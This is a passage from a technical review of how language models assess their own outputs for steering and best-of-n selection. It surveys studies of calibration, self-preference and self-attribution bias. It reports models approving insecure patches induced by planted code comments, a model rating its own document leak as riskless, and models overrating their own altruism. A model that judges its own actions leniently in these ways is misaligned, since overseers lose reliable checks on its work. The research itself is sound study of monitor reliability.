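C measures how rarely the generator produces what the target requires. If the target is to produce only good outputs, C is 1/p. The quantity ε² is the judge's mean squared error over the generator's ordinary outputs. Drawing more samples shrinks the first term, because a good output is more likely to be among them, but increases the second, because they are also more likely to include an output that the judge badly overrates.

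A judge can have a small average error and still overrate such an output. Suppose a judge scores 99% of outputs correctly but gives 1 to the other 1%, which deserve 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.01, but 100 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one of these overrated outputs, and no other output can score higher. An audit of a few dozen ordinary outputs could easily miss the problem.

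Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss really does grow as the second term describes. Their alternative picks a reply with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The guarantee for this method doesn't get worse as N grows, and no method can have one that is better by more than a constant factor. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) takes a related approach. It fixes in advance how strongly high scores should count and uses extra computation to sample more exactly from the resulting distribution, whereas best-of-n favours high scores more strongly with every extra sample.

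These methods still need someone to decide how much to trust the judge. The best setting for Huang and colleagues' method depends on ε, and Khalaf and colleagues choose theirs by comparing the judge's scores with true scores on a calibration set. A model can't make that comparison from its own verdicts, so the comparison requires an external check.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the average quality of outputs after the judge's scores have reweighted them, minus the average quality before. Reweighting can mean dropping the rejected outputs or making high-scoring ones more common. The gap is positive when the weights and the true quality are positively correlated across the generator's outputs. With a Yes/No judge it works out as

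gap = p(1 − p)(t − f) / s

where s is again the share of outputs that the judge accepts. For the three judges in the first table, the gap is 22, 2 and 6 percentage points.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the gap is zero when the generator always succeeds or always fails on a prompt, however good the judge is. The same holds under greedy decoding, which gives the same reply every time. SelfControl and LatentSeek can produce new replies even then, because they change the hidden states. But t and f may be different for the new replies, so measurements on ordinary outputs don't guarantee that the judge will work on steered ones.

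A 5-point gap means more for a generator with 90% accuracy than for one with 30%, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap on each prompt by the room left for improvement. The discerning judge gains 22 of a possible 40 points, or 55%.

### Whether a model can learn anything from itself

One objection is that a model's judgement of its own reply can't add knowledge, because both come from the same weights. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect this with the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about its source. If a model knows about the world only through its training, nothing it writes can contain more information about the world than its weights do.

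The theorem limits what the weights contain, but a single pass of generation may not use all of it. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes a lot of work, whereas checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A model that can multiply may be unable to work out the factors but still recognise them when they appear among its guesses. When judging, the model also has the whole reply as input, whereas it had to generate the first words before the rest existed.

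Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for shifting a model towards the outputs it already rates most highly. The rating can be a judge's verdict, but their theorems use the probability the model gives to the whole reply. Suppose 60% of a model's replies to a problem begin with "So" and split evenly between three different solutions. The other 40% begin with "First" and are all the same solution, which gives the answer 12. Greedy decoding picks "So", the more probable first word, and ends in a solution with a probability of 20%, even though the reply that gives 12 has a probability of 40%. Drawing ten replies and keeping the most probable one finds the 40% reply 99% of the time.

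The answer 12 may still be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of selection with up to 50 replies per question, using seven models and six sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. It beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and question set, but it didn't always beat greedy decoding. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of replies grew, partly because short replies tend to be more probable, so the program chose replies that skipped the reasoning. Selecting by a judge's score can cause the same over-selection.

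The generator must also be able to produce the better output. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, methods that learn only from sampled replies and their probabilities need a number of samples inversely proportional to the best reply's probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, ten samples have about a 1% chance of including the best reply.

Self-assessment is therefore most likely to help when judging uses something that generation missed, such as a calculation done in reverse or a view of the finished text. Tone and toxicity fit fairly well, since a model writing its first sentence can't fully predict the rest of the text. A model that already checks its work as it writes presumably has less to gain. Consistent with this, when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

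The model must be able to do the checking itself, even when a task is easy to check in principle. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models that Song and colleagues tested gained from judging their own solutions. In RAIN's test, having LLaMA 7B choose among 500 replies failed because it couldn't do the checking either.

The argument is weakest for isolated facts, because the model judges an answer from the same memory it used to write it. Song and colleagues found gaps below one percentage point on factual questions. If the memory is wrong, sharpening makes the output worse. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time. If a program draws five answers and keeps the one the model finds most probable, it keeps "Canberra" only when all five answers are "Canberra", so the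 share of correct answers falls from 30% to 0.2%.

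## Studies that measure how accurate self-assessment is

To measure how well a model can tell its good outputs from its bad ones, researchers need an independent standard, such as a reference answer, a human rating or a program that checks the text. Reference answers are the easiest to find, so much of the research uses factual questions. Fewer studies measure how well a model judges whether its reply followed instructions, though that judgement matters more for steering.

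### P(True) and the size of the model

Kadavath and colleagues measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, in four models ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems, completed stories and wrote short programs.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 proposed answers with correct verdicts made it reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC much less. Such examples are therefore necessary if a program accepts every reply scoring above 50%, but help little if it only ranks replies.

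The model also judged an answer more accurately when the prompt first showed it several of its own answers to the same question. For the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", the prompt listed five brainstormed answers, two of which were Thomas Jefferson, and then asked whether James Monroe was correct. This helped considerably with short answers, but less with programs and mathematical solutions. A steering method that samples several replies already has such a list, so using the technique would take little extra computation.

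Larger models were better judges in almost all cases. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. But large models' answers were harder for models of every size to classify than small models' answers, so larger models have a harder task when they judge their own answers.

These two effects may explain why a later study found no benefit from size. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested five models, ranging from one with 3 billion weights to GPT-4.1. One of the five, GPT-OSS-120B, also served as the marker and compared every model's answers with the reference answers. These are the results for P(True) at the two ends of the range:

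| Question set | GPT-4.1: correct answers | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Ministral 3B: correct answers | Ministral 3B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65% | 0.71 | 36% | 0.57 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 56% | 0.62 | 35% | 0.67 |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 42% | 0.64 | 20% | 0.65 |

GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly, but the small model was slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on two of the three sets. Each model judged only its own answers, so this doesn't show that the small model is an equally good judge in general. But steering relies on a model judging its own answers, which both models did only modestly well here.

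### Whether a reply follows its instructions

*Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell when a reply breaks its instructions, which even a true reply can do. It uses IFEval, 541 prompts with instructions that a simple program can check, such as avoiding a keyword or ending with an exact phrase. The four models tested, LLaMA-2-chat 7B and 13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, followed between 54% and 64% of the instructions.

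The researchers compared several ways of getting a score for each reply:

- For stated confidence, the model reads the instruction and the reply and writes a score from 0 to 9.
- For normalised P(True), the model chooses between (A) "Follow instructions" and (B) "Not follow instructions", and the program computes the score in the same way as the suffix score.
- Perplexity and sequence probability come from the token probabilities of the reply itself, with no question asked. Perplexity averages over the tokens, while sequence probability multiplies them together and so falls as a reply gets longer.
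- A probe is a small linear classifier that the researchers train on the model's hidden states, using replies that they have already labelled as compliant or not.

The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models. Only the first column of figures measures self-assessment, because the replies in the other columns came from GPT-4 or a mixture of models.

| Method | Own replies | Obvious violations | Subtle violations | Replies from several models |
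|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50–0.53 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.47–0.57 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Perplexity | 0.43–0.48 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Sequence probability | 0.48–0.61 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Probe | – | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |

The models were close to guessing when they judged their own replies. LLaMA-2 13B followed 57% of its instructions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53. If a program drew two independent replies and kept the one with the higher stated confidence, the share of kept replies that follow the instruction would rise only from 57% to 58.5%. With an AUROC of 0.72, it would rise to 68%. Both estimates assume that the model ranks replies to the same prompt as well as it ranks replies to different prompts.

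Heo and colleagues suspected that results on IFEval reflect the length and general quality of replies as well as the ability to judge compliance. Replies that broke their instructions tended to be longer, which gives sequence probability an advantage unrelated to understanding the instruction. When LLaMA-2 7B had to write without punctuation, its successful replies averaged 49 tokens and its failures 246. When asked to state its confidence, the same model gave an average score of 7.0 to weak replies that followed their instruction and 7.4 to good replies that broke it. The prompt probably contributed to this, since it asked for a score of "overall performance" and not of compliance alone.

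The researchers had GPT-4 write replies of similar length and kept only the high-quality ones. One prompt was to write a short résumé containing the keywords "friends" and "Hanson". The compliant version contains both words, the obvious violation contains neither, and the subtle violation contains only "Hanson". Every model judged the same replies, so none had easier mistakes to find.

With these distractions removed, the models detected obvious violations fairly well. Stated confidence fell almost to the level of guessing when the violations were subtle, and only Phi-3-mini's normalised P(True) scored above 0.6. This drop suggests that the models relied on a general impression of whether the reply fitted the request, since checking for each keyword in turn would catch both kinds of violation equally easily.

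This is a particular problem for steering, because selection changes the mix of errors. If the program rejects résumés with neither keyword, most of the remaining violations are ones the judge can't detect. An AUROC measured on ordinary replies will then overstate how much a second round of selection can achieve.

The probe did best on obvious violations, and Heo and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about compliance that is missing from the models' verdicts. But the probe was no better than the verdicts at finding subtle violations, and it needs labelled replies, whereas one of the main attractions of self-assessment is that it doesn't. The probe's results on the replies from several models are also uncertain, because only 12 replies were to instructions to answer in a particular language, and the researchers held out 30% of those for testing. Leaving out this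 type of instruction lowers the range of averages from 0.61–0.72 to 0.59–0.68.

The type of instruction made little difference to how accurate the verdicts were. For obvious violations, the AUROC of LLaMA-2 13B's stated confidence was between 0.65 and 0.68 for all eight types, including the instruction to avoid punctuation, which the model obeyed in only 14% of its own replies. So a model can sometimes recognise a failure that it rarely avoids, and rejecting and resampling is most useful in that situation.

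All four models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and a current model may well catch a missing keyword. But newer models still have trouble with guidelines that require more interpretation. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested whether 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, make claims about a user without evidence. Each model received three facts about an invented person and did tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. It then listed the claims its reply had made about the person and classified each as grounded, reasonable, stereotyped or fabricated. Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the 12, classified the claims independently. On a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time about whether they went beyond the evidence.

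According to the outside judge, between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were stereotyped or fabricated. The models' own figures ranged much more widely:

| Model | Unsupported claims, own verdict | Unsupported claims, outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 40.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across the 12 models, those that made more unsupported claims tended to report fewer of them. The rank correlation was −0.60, although with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models apply the labels more strictly than others. If so, a cutoff that works for one model may accept nearly everything from another.

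Within a single model, the self-assessments were more useful. They separated replies with many unsupported claims from replies with few at an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.83, and nine of the 12 models scored above 0.75. Part of this accuracy may come from telling the tasks apart. In the gift recommendations, 27% of claims were unsupported, compared with 58% in the apartment descriptions, so a model could score well by rating every apartment description harshly, even if it couldn't tell which of two descriptions had fewer unsupported claims.

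### Choosing among a model's own answers

Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of choice directly in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. They had the model generate several answers to each question and then pick one of them. To compare generating and discriminating on the same scale, they used the score of a randomly chosen answer for generating and the score of the model's pick for discriminating.

The experiment tested 14 models, from LLaMA-2 7B to GPT-4-turbo, on GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench. MT-Bench consists of open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 scored the replies out of 10.

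In 54 of 56 comparisons, the model's picks were not significantly better than random ones. On average, using the model's picks instead of random ones changed accuracy by −0.8 percentage points on GSM8K, −1.0 on TriviaQA and +0.1 on TruthfulQA, and changed the MT-Bench score by −0.06. The two significant gains were small. On TriviaQA, LLaMA-2 70B scored 53.2% with random picks and 56.4% with its own, and GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 67.1% to 69.2%. LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on the same questions.

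These results are weaker evidence against self-assessment than they may appear. A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially on MT-Bench, which had only 160 test cases. The strongest models also improved in nearly every comparison. For example, LLaMA-3 70B Instruct rose from 8.60 to 8.79 on MT-Bench, and GPT-4-turbo rose from 77.4% to 79.1% on TruthfulQA.

There may also have been little room for improvement. GPT-4-turbo already got 93.6% of GSM8K problems right, so a perfect judge could have added at most 6.4 points, and less if all the candidates for some problems were wrong. The model's picks added 0.7 points. Reporting a perfect judge's score on the same candidates would show how much of the shortfall came from poor judgement and how much from a lack of variety among the candidates.

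Jiang and colleagues gave the model two or three times as many worked examples, added reasoning to the examples, and had it score each answer separately instead of comparing them, but these changes had little effect. Changing the wrong answers had a much larger effect. When they replaced wrong trivia answers with correct answers to unrelated questions, the models' picks became much better than random. Multiplying or dividing wrong GSM8K answers by 100 also helped. The models could apparently reject an answer that didn't fit the question, but not one they had found plausible themselves. This closely resembles the difference between obvious and subtle violations in Heo and colleagues' tests.

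Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2 gained between 4 and 6 percentage points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Both originally learned to fill in gaps in a text, whereas the other models learned to predict the next token. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-token training favours generating over judging, but the two groups also learned from different data, so the cause remains uncertain.

Kapikiran and colleagues also had models choose among up to four of their own answers to each question. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's choices were correct 73.6% of the time, compared with 65.0% for a single answer from greedy decoding. Most of that improvement was possible without asking the model for a verdict, since taking the candidate to which it had given the highest probability achieved 71.9%. Asking for a verdict added only 1.7 points on both TruthfulQA and MMLU, and 0.2 on MedMCQA.

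### Stated confidence and internal probabilities

A model can state its confidence as a number, or a program can calculate it from the model's token probabilities. Many commercial APIs don't provide those probabilities, which leaves only the stated number, and with small models that number can be almost useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

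Large current models can do much better with stated numbers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 100 TriviaQA questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. The confidence that each model stated along with its answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek. When the researchers asked afterwards how likely the answer was to be true, the figures were 0.96 and 0.92. (They call this P(True), but here the models wrote the number out.)

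Both models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, so these figures depend on only eight errors by Sonnet and nine by DeepSeek. One more mistake made with complete confidence would lower either model's AUROC by about 0.1. Faulty reference answers can also distort the figures, because a correct answer marked as wrong makes a well-calibrated model look overconfident. DeepSeek appeared to make 14 mistakes at first, but four of those answers turned out to be correct, and the researchers dropped a fifth question because its answer was disputed.

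The scores were less reliable for setting a cutoff than for ranking answers. When asked afterwards, DeepSeek gave an average confidence of 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. Rewording the question without changing the answer moved 4% to 9% of answers across a cutoff of 0.8. A developer who sets a cutoff therefore has to keep the exact wording used to choose it.

Meyer and colleagues also found clear cases of shared errors when they had each model answer every question three more times. For four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight, all three new answers repeated the mistake. Agreement between the new answers and the first had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, making it a much weaker signal of whether the first answer was correct than stated confidence.

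Asking a model to judge its answer again may add as little as asking it to answer again. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracks P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct, over two turns of conversation. P(True) ranked correct answers above incorrect ones well at both turns, but barely changed when the user asked again or agreed. It changed mainly when a rival answer contradicted the model's own. This suggests that a steering program should show the judge an alternative reply instead of repeating the question, much as Kadavath and colleagues did with their brainstormed answers.

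Stated confidence seems to be inaccurate partly because models put their uncertainty into words poorly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examines a model's hidden states before and after training it to state its confidence accurately. The uncertainty signal was already there before training, which mainly improved how the model turned it into a number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for confidence read from token probabilities, whose AUROC was 0.84 before calibration training and 0.88 afterwards on questions like those used in training. A training-free method that can read these probabilities can therefore get most of the benefit of calibration training, while one that relies on written numbers may lose much of it.

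### Questions about the text and questions about the model

Some of SelfControl's questions are about the reply, which the judge can read, but others, such as "Are you sad?", are about the model itself. Studies of introspection, a model's ability to report on its own states and habits, give much less reason to trust what a model says about itself.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say they would do in a situation with what they do. The correlation was 0.04 when the question described the situation only abstractly, 0.16 when it concerned AI assistants in general, and 0.22 when the model had to choose between two situations. The models' reports seem to reflect common beliefs about AI systems more than anything specific to the model, and they understated harmful behaviour. The result suggests that an appended question should be about the text it follows, but it doesn't show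 that these models would misjudge a finished text, since they had none to assess.

A model can also follow a rule without being able to list it when asked. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to leave out five particular ingredients. Training raised compliance from 4% to 90% but lowered the models' score for listing their constraints from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The models did better when asked in another way, and their verbal reports were more accurate than a probe of their hidden states. The probe outperformed a simple guess based on how often the model avoided each ingredient by only 6.4 percentage points. Probes therefore aren't reliably better than models' own verdicts, though Heo and colleagues found that they were better at detecting obvious violations.

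Training a model to report on its own behaviour helps, but its reports are still often wrong. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tests add-ons that train models to disclose behaviours researchers have planted in them, such as switching into French. The new add-ons produced a correct report in 66% of cases on average, compared with 39% for an earlier type. The earlier type always disclosed one French-related behaviour but never disclosed a very similar one. Since even models trained to self-report fail in about a third of cases, a developer shouldn't treat the failure of a model without this training to report a violation as evidence that there was none.

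### Which guidelines a model can judge

The case against using self-assessment at all is clearest for countable guidelines, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The models that Heo and colleagues tested missed many small violations, while a few lines of code find every one. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs to check formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and a model to judge only the remaining constraints.

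For factual guidelines, such as "the answer is correct", self-assessment ranks answers better than chance, and strong models can rank answers to trivia questions very well. A low score is a good reason to look an answer up, but a model can also give a wrong answer a high score if it makes the same mistake when judging as when answering.

SelfControl's examples rely on guidelines about tone more than any other kind, but none of these studies compares a model's verdicts on the tone of its own replies with human ratings. Models might be expected to judge tone well, since the evidence is all in the text and classifying sentiment is a familiar task for them. But their accuracy may depend heavily on size and training. In RAIN's tests, LLaMA 7B's verdicts on harmlessness, which also depend on reading the text, were barely better than guessing. A developer can check a particular model fairly cheaply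 by having people rate a few hundred of its replies.

Vague guidelines, such as "be altruistic" or "don't overclaim", are hard even for outside judges to apply. *K-Bench* (2026) had three judge models assess 1,602 attempts by AI agents at real scientific requests. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54% of the attempts, but all three found it in only 13%. Models can also overrate themselves on broad traits. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average, while their choices were altruistic 65.6% of the time. Narrower guidelines are easier to judge, and sometimes they make a judge unnecessary. For example, "don't overclaim" might become "every figure in the summary appears in the results file", which a program can check.

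## Experiments on judging one's own work

Using one model as both generator and judge can seem circular, but that complaint lumps together three effects with different causes and different remedies:

- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of others beyond what their quality warrants. Between two equally cheerful replies to the candy-store sentence, the judge picks the one it wrote, even though nothing in the text says who wrote which.
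- Self-attribution bias is a judge's tendency to rate the same output more kindly when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. The judge gives "Oh no!" a higher score just after writing it than it would if a user pasted the same words into a new conversation.
- Shared errors are mistakes that a model makes both as generator and as judge, such as taking Sydney for the capital of Australia.

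An experiment can isolate each effect by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same:

| Effect | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The quality of the output and the way the conversation presents it | Who wrote it |
| Self-attribution bias | The output, word for word | Whether the conversation presents it as the judge's own |
| Shared errors | The faulty output and the way the conversation presents it | Whether the judge is the generator or an unrelated model |

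Without such controls, a model's mistaken belief can look like self-preference. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will choose its own answer, "Sydney", over another model's "Canberra", but it would choose "Sydney" whoever had written it.

### Self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) provided early evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, where they had models compare summaries of news articles. The models favoured their own summaries, and the models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more.

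A model may also favour its own output because that output is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. Models that did the tasks better also judged them better, and much of the capable models' self-preference was for answers that were in fact better. However, Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, reports that strong models are better judges overall but lose more accuracy than weak ones when their own answer is wrong.

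Later experiments therefore focus on outputs that fail a criterion, where the judge has no good reason to favour its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge their own and one another's outputs against lists of criteria, giving a separate verdict on each criterion. This is close to what a judge does with a guideline in steering. For each judge, they measured how often it marked failed criteria as met. They divided this rate for the judge's own outputs by its average rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the ratios for five judges, with 95% confidence intervals. In IFEval the criteria are simple instructions such as "no commas", and in LiveCodeBench they are hidden unit tests that a program should pass.

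| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |

On IFEval, only Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B showed a statistically significant bias, and it was modest. GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is high partly because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' incorrect programs. It can't wrongly pass more than 100% of its own failures, so a ratio of 20 means it wrongly passed at most 5% of the other models'.

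GPT-5's failures might also just be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and 0 in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the bias.

Shared errors could explain much of the rest. The grouping adjusts for programs that are hard for judges in general, but not for those that are hard for GPT-5 in particular. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it will write a program that fails the tests and may then misread the problem again when it predicts the results. It would then judge its own program too favorably even if it had no preference for its own writing.

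On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with many subjective grading criteria, the reference was a majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would predict, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points more. Five of the 12 judges gave themselves lower scores than their leniency would predict.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They collected answers from 20 models to the same 100 requests, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them, and paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each model then compared its own answers with similarly scored answers from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. It counted as preferring its own answer only if it picked that answer both times. The researchers took the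 rate at which this happened and subtracted the rate at which the model consistently picked a given answer when neither was its own.

Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.23.

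Subtracting the baseline removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. The baseline comes from pairs of other models' answers, and either answer in a pair can be the one whose rate is measured, so it is roughly half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it doesn't adjust for a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them. Such a judge would seem to favour itself, but it would favour any other model that writes long answers just as much. Some of the negative results are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 had a bias of −0.10, but its baseline was only 10.5%, which means that its verdict changed with the order in about four out of five pairs.

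*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the earlier findings. When a question is too hard for a model, the model may answer wrongly and also judge almost at random, so some of its votes will go to its own wrong answer. To separate this from self-preference, the researchers took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured the probability that the judge voted for that one. They counted only the amount by which the first probability exceeded the second as self-preference.

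They repeated four earlier experiments in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared with the substitute answer, leaving 10.4%. These are some of the individual results:

| Task | Judge | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
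| MMLU | Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| MBPP+ (programming) | Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8% | +10.3 points |
| News summaries | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The last row comes from a repeat of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each voted for their own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior summaries. This removes the evidence of self-preference, but the figures are so negative that the match was probably imperfect. The substitute summary only had to lose to the same reference summary, so it may often have been better than the judge's own.

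Some bias remained among Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, where the excess rose with each step in model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion, although the largest model had only 50 wrong answers to judge. Having the judge reason step by step before voting gave mixed results and tended to increase the excess for Qwen models.

For steering, how often the judge votes wrongly matters more than why. Qwen2.5 72B would still have voted for about 43% of another model's inferior MMLU answers, and a wrong answer that passes because the judge is unsure does as much harm as one that passes because the judge wrote it. Pure self-preference is one of the less damaging faults here, because when a program chooses only among the judge's own replies, giving them all the same bonus doesn't change their ranking. The bonus matters when a reply has to pass a fixed threshold, as in RAIN and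 LatentSeek, or is compared with text from another source.

### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the output the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They tested ten models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, in three formats:

- In the same-turn format, the model writes an output and rates it within a single response.
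- In the previous-turn format, the output stands in the conversation as the model's last message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the fresh-context format, the user supplies the output in a new conversation and asks for a rating.

One task was to fix a reported problem in a real software project. The model wrote a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, and rated how likely it was to be correct. The project's own tests showed whether the patch worked. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong but plausible patches would be common. The AUROC figures appear to come from patches by GPT-5, rated either by GPT-5 itself or by Claude Sonnet 4, and not from an average over the ten models:

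| Format | Judge rates its own patches | Judge rates another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The judge rated a failing patch above a working one in about 1 pair out of 100 in a fresh context, compared with 11 out of 100 in the same turn. Ratings in the same turn were a little higher for working patches and rose more for failing ones, so the gap between them narrowed. This is worse for steering than raising every rating equally, because it affects the ranking.

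The bias also affected safety judgements. In one experiment, the researchers planted comments in code that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents by email at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts towards a harsher rating were five to ten times rarer. Every model showed the bias, though not all of them showed it in every setting.

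The format had much less effect on outputs from other models. When Khullar and colleagues placed another model's patch in the judge's previous turn, the ratings usually stayed close to those from a fresh context. So the prompt format alone doesn't explain the leniency. The judge seems to respond to something in its own text, perhaps because training rewards models for staying consistent with what they have already written. But ratings also shifted in scenarios where an assistant dealt with scam emails and malware warnings, even though the judge hadn't produced the actions. Seven of the ten models also rated essays they hadn't written more harshly when the essays appeared as their own.

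Developers can easily miss the problem because they usually test a judge on a fixed set of outputs from other sources. In the patch experiment, such a test would have shown an AUROC of 0.99 for formats that scored 0.89 and 0.92 in actual use. A threshold chosen on those outputs would also let through more bad patches than the developer expected.

Explicitly telling the judge who had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, the average rating usually changed by no more than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the judge, attributed it to another model or didn't name an author. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length before rating the security of its own code didn't consistently reduce the bias either.

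*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding about stated authorship. To prevent writing style from revealing the author, the researchers had ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200, and repeat this 30 times. The models then scored one another's choices and their own from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

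When the judges didn't know who had made a choice, seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores than the others'. This apparent self-preference fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose ratings barely varied. For each quality they rated, those two judges gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time.

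Next, they took choices of similar quality and labelled them as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The self-label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the other label. It made no difference whether the label was true:

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Actually the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
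| Actually another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

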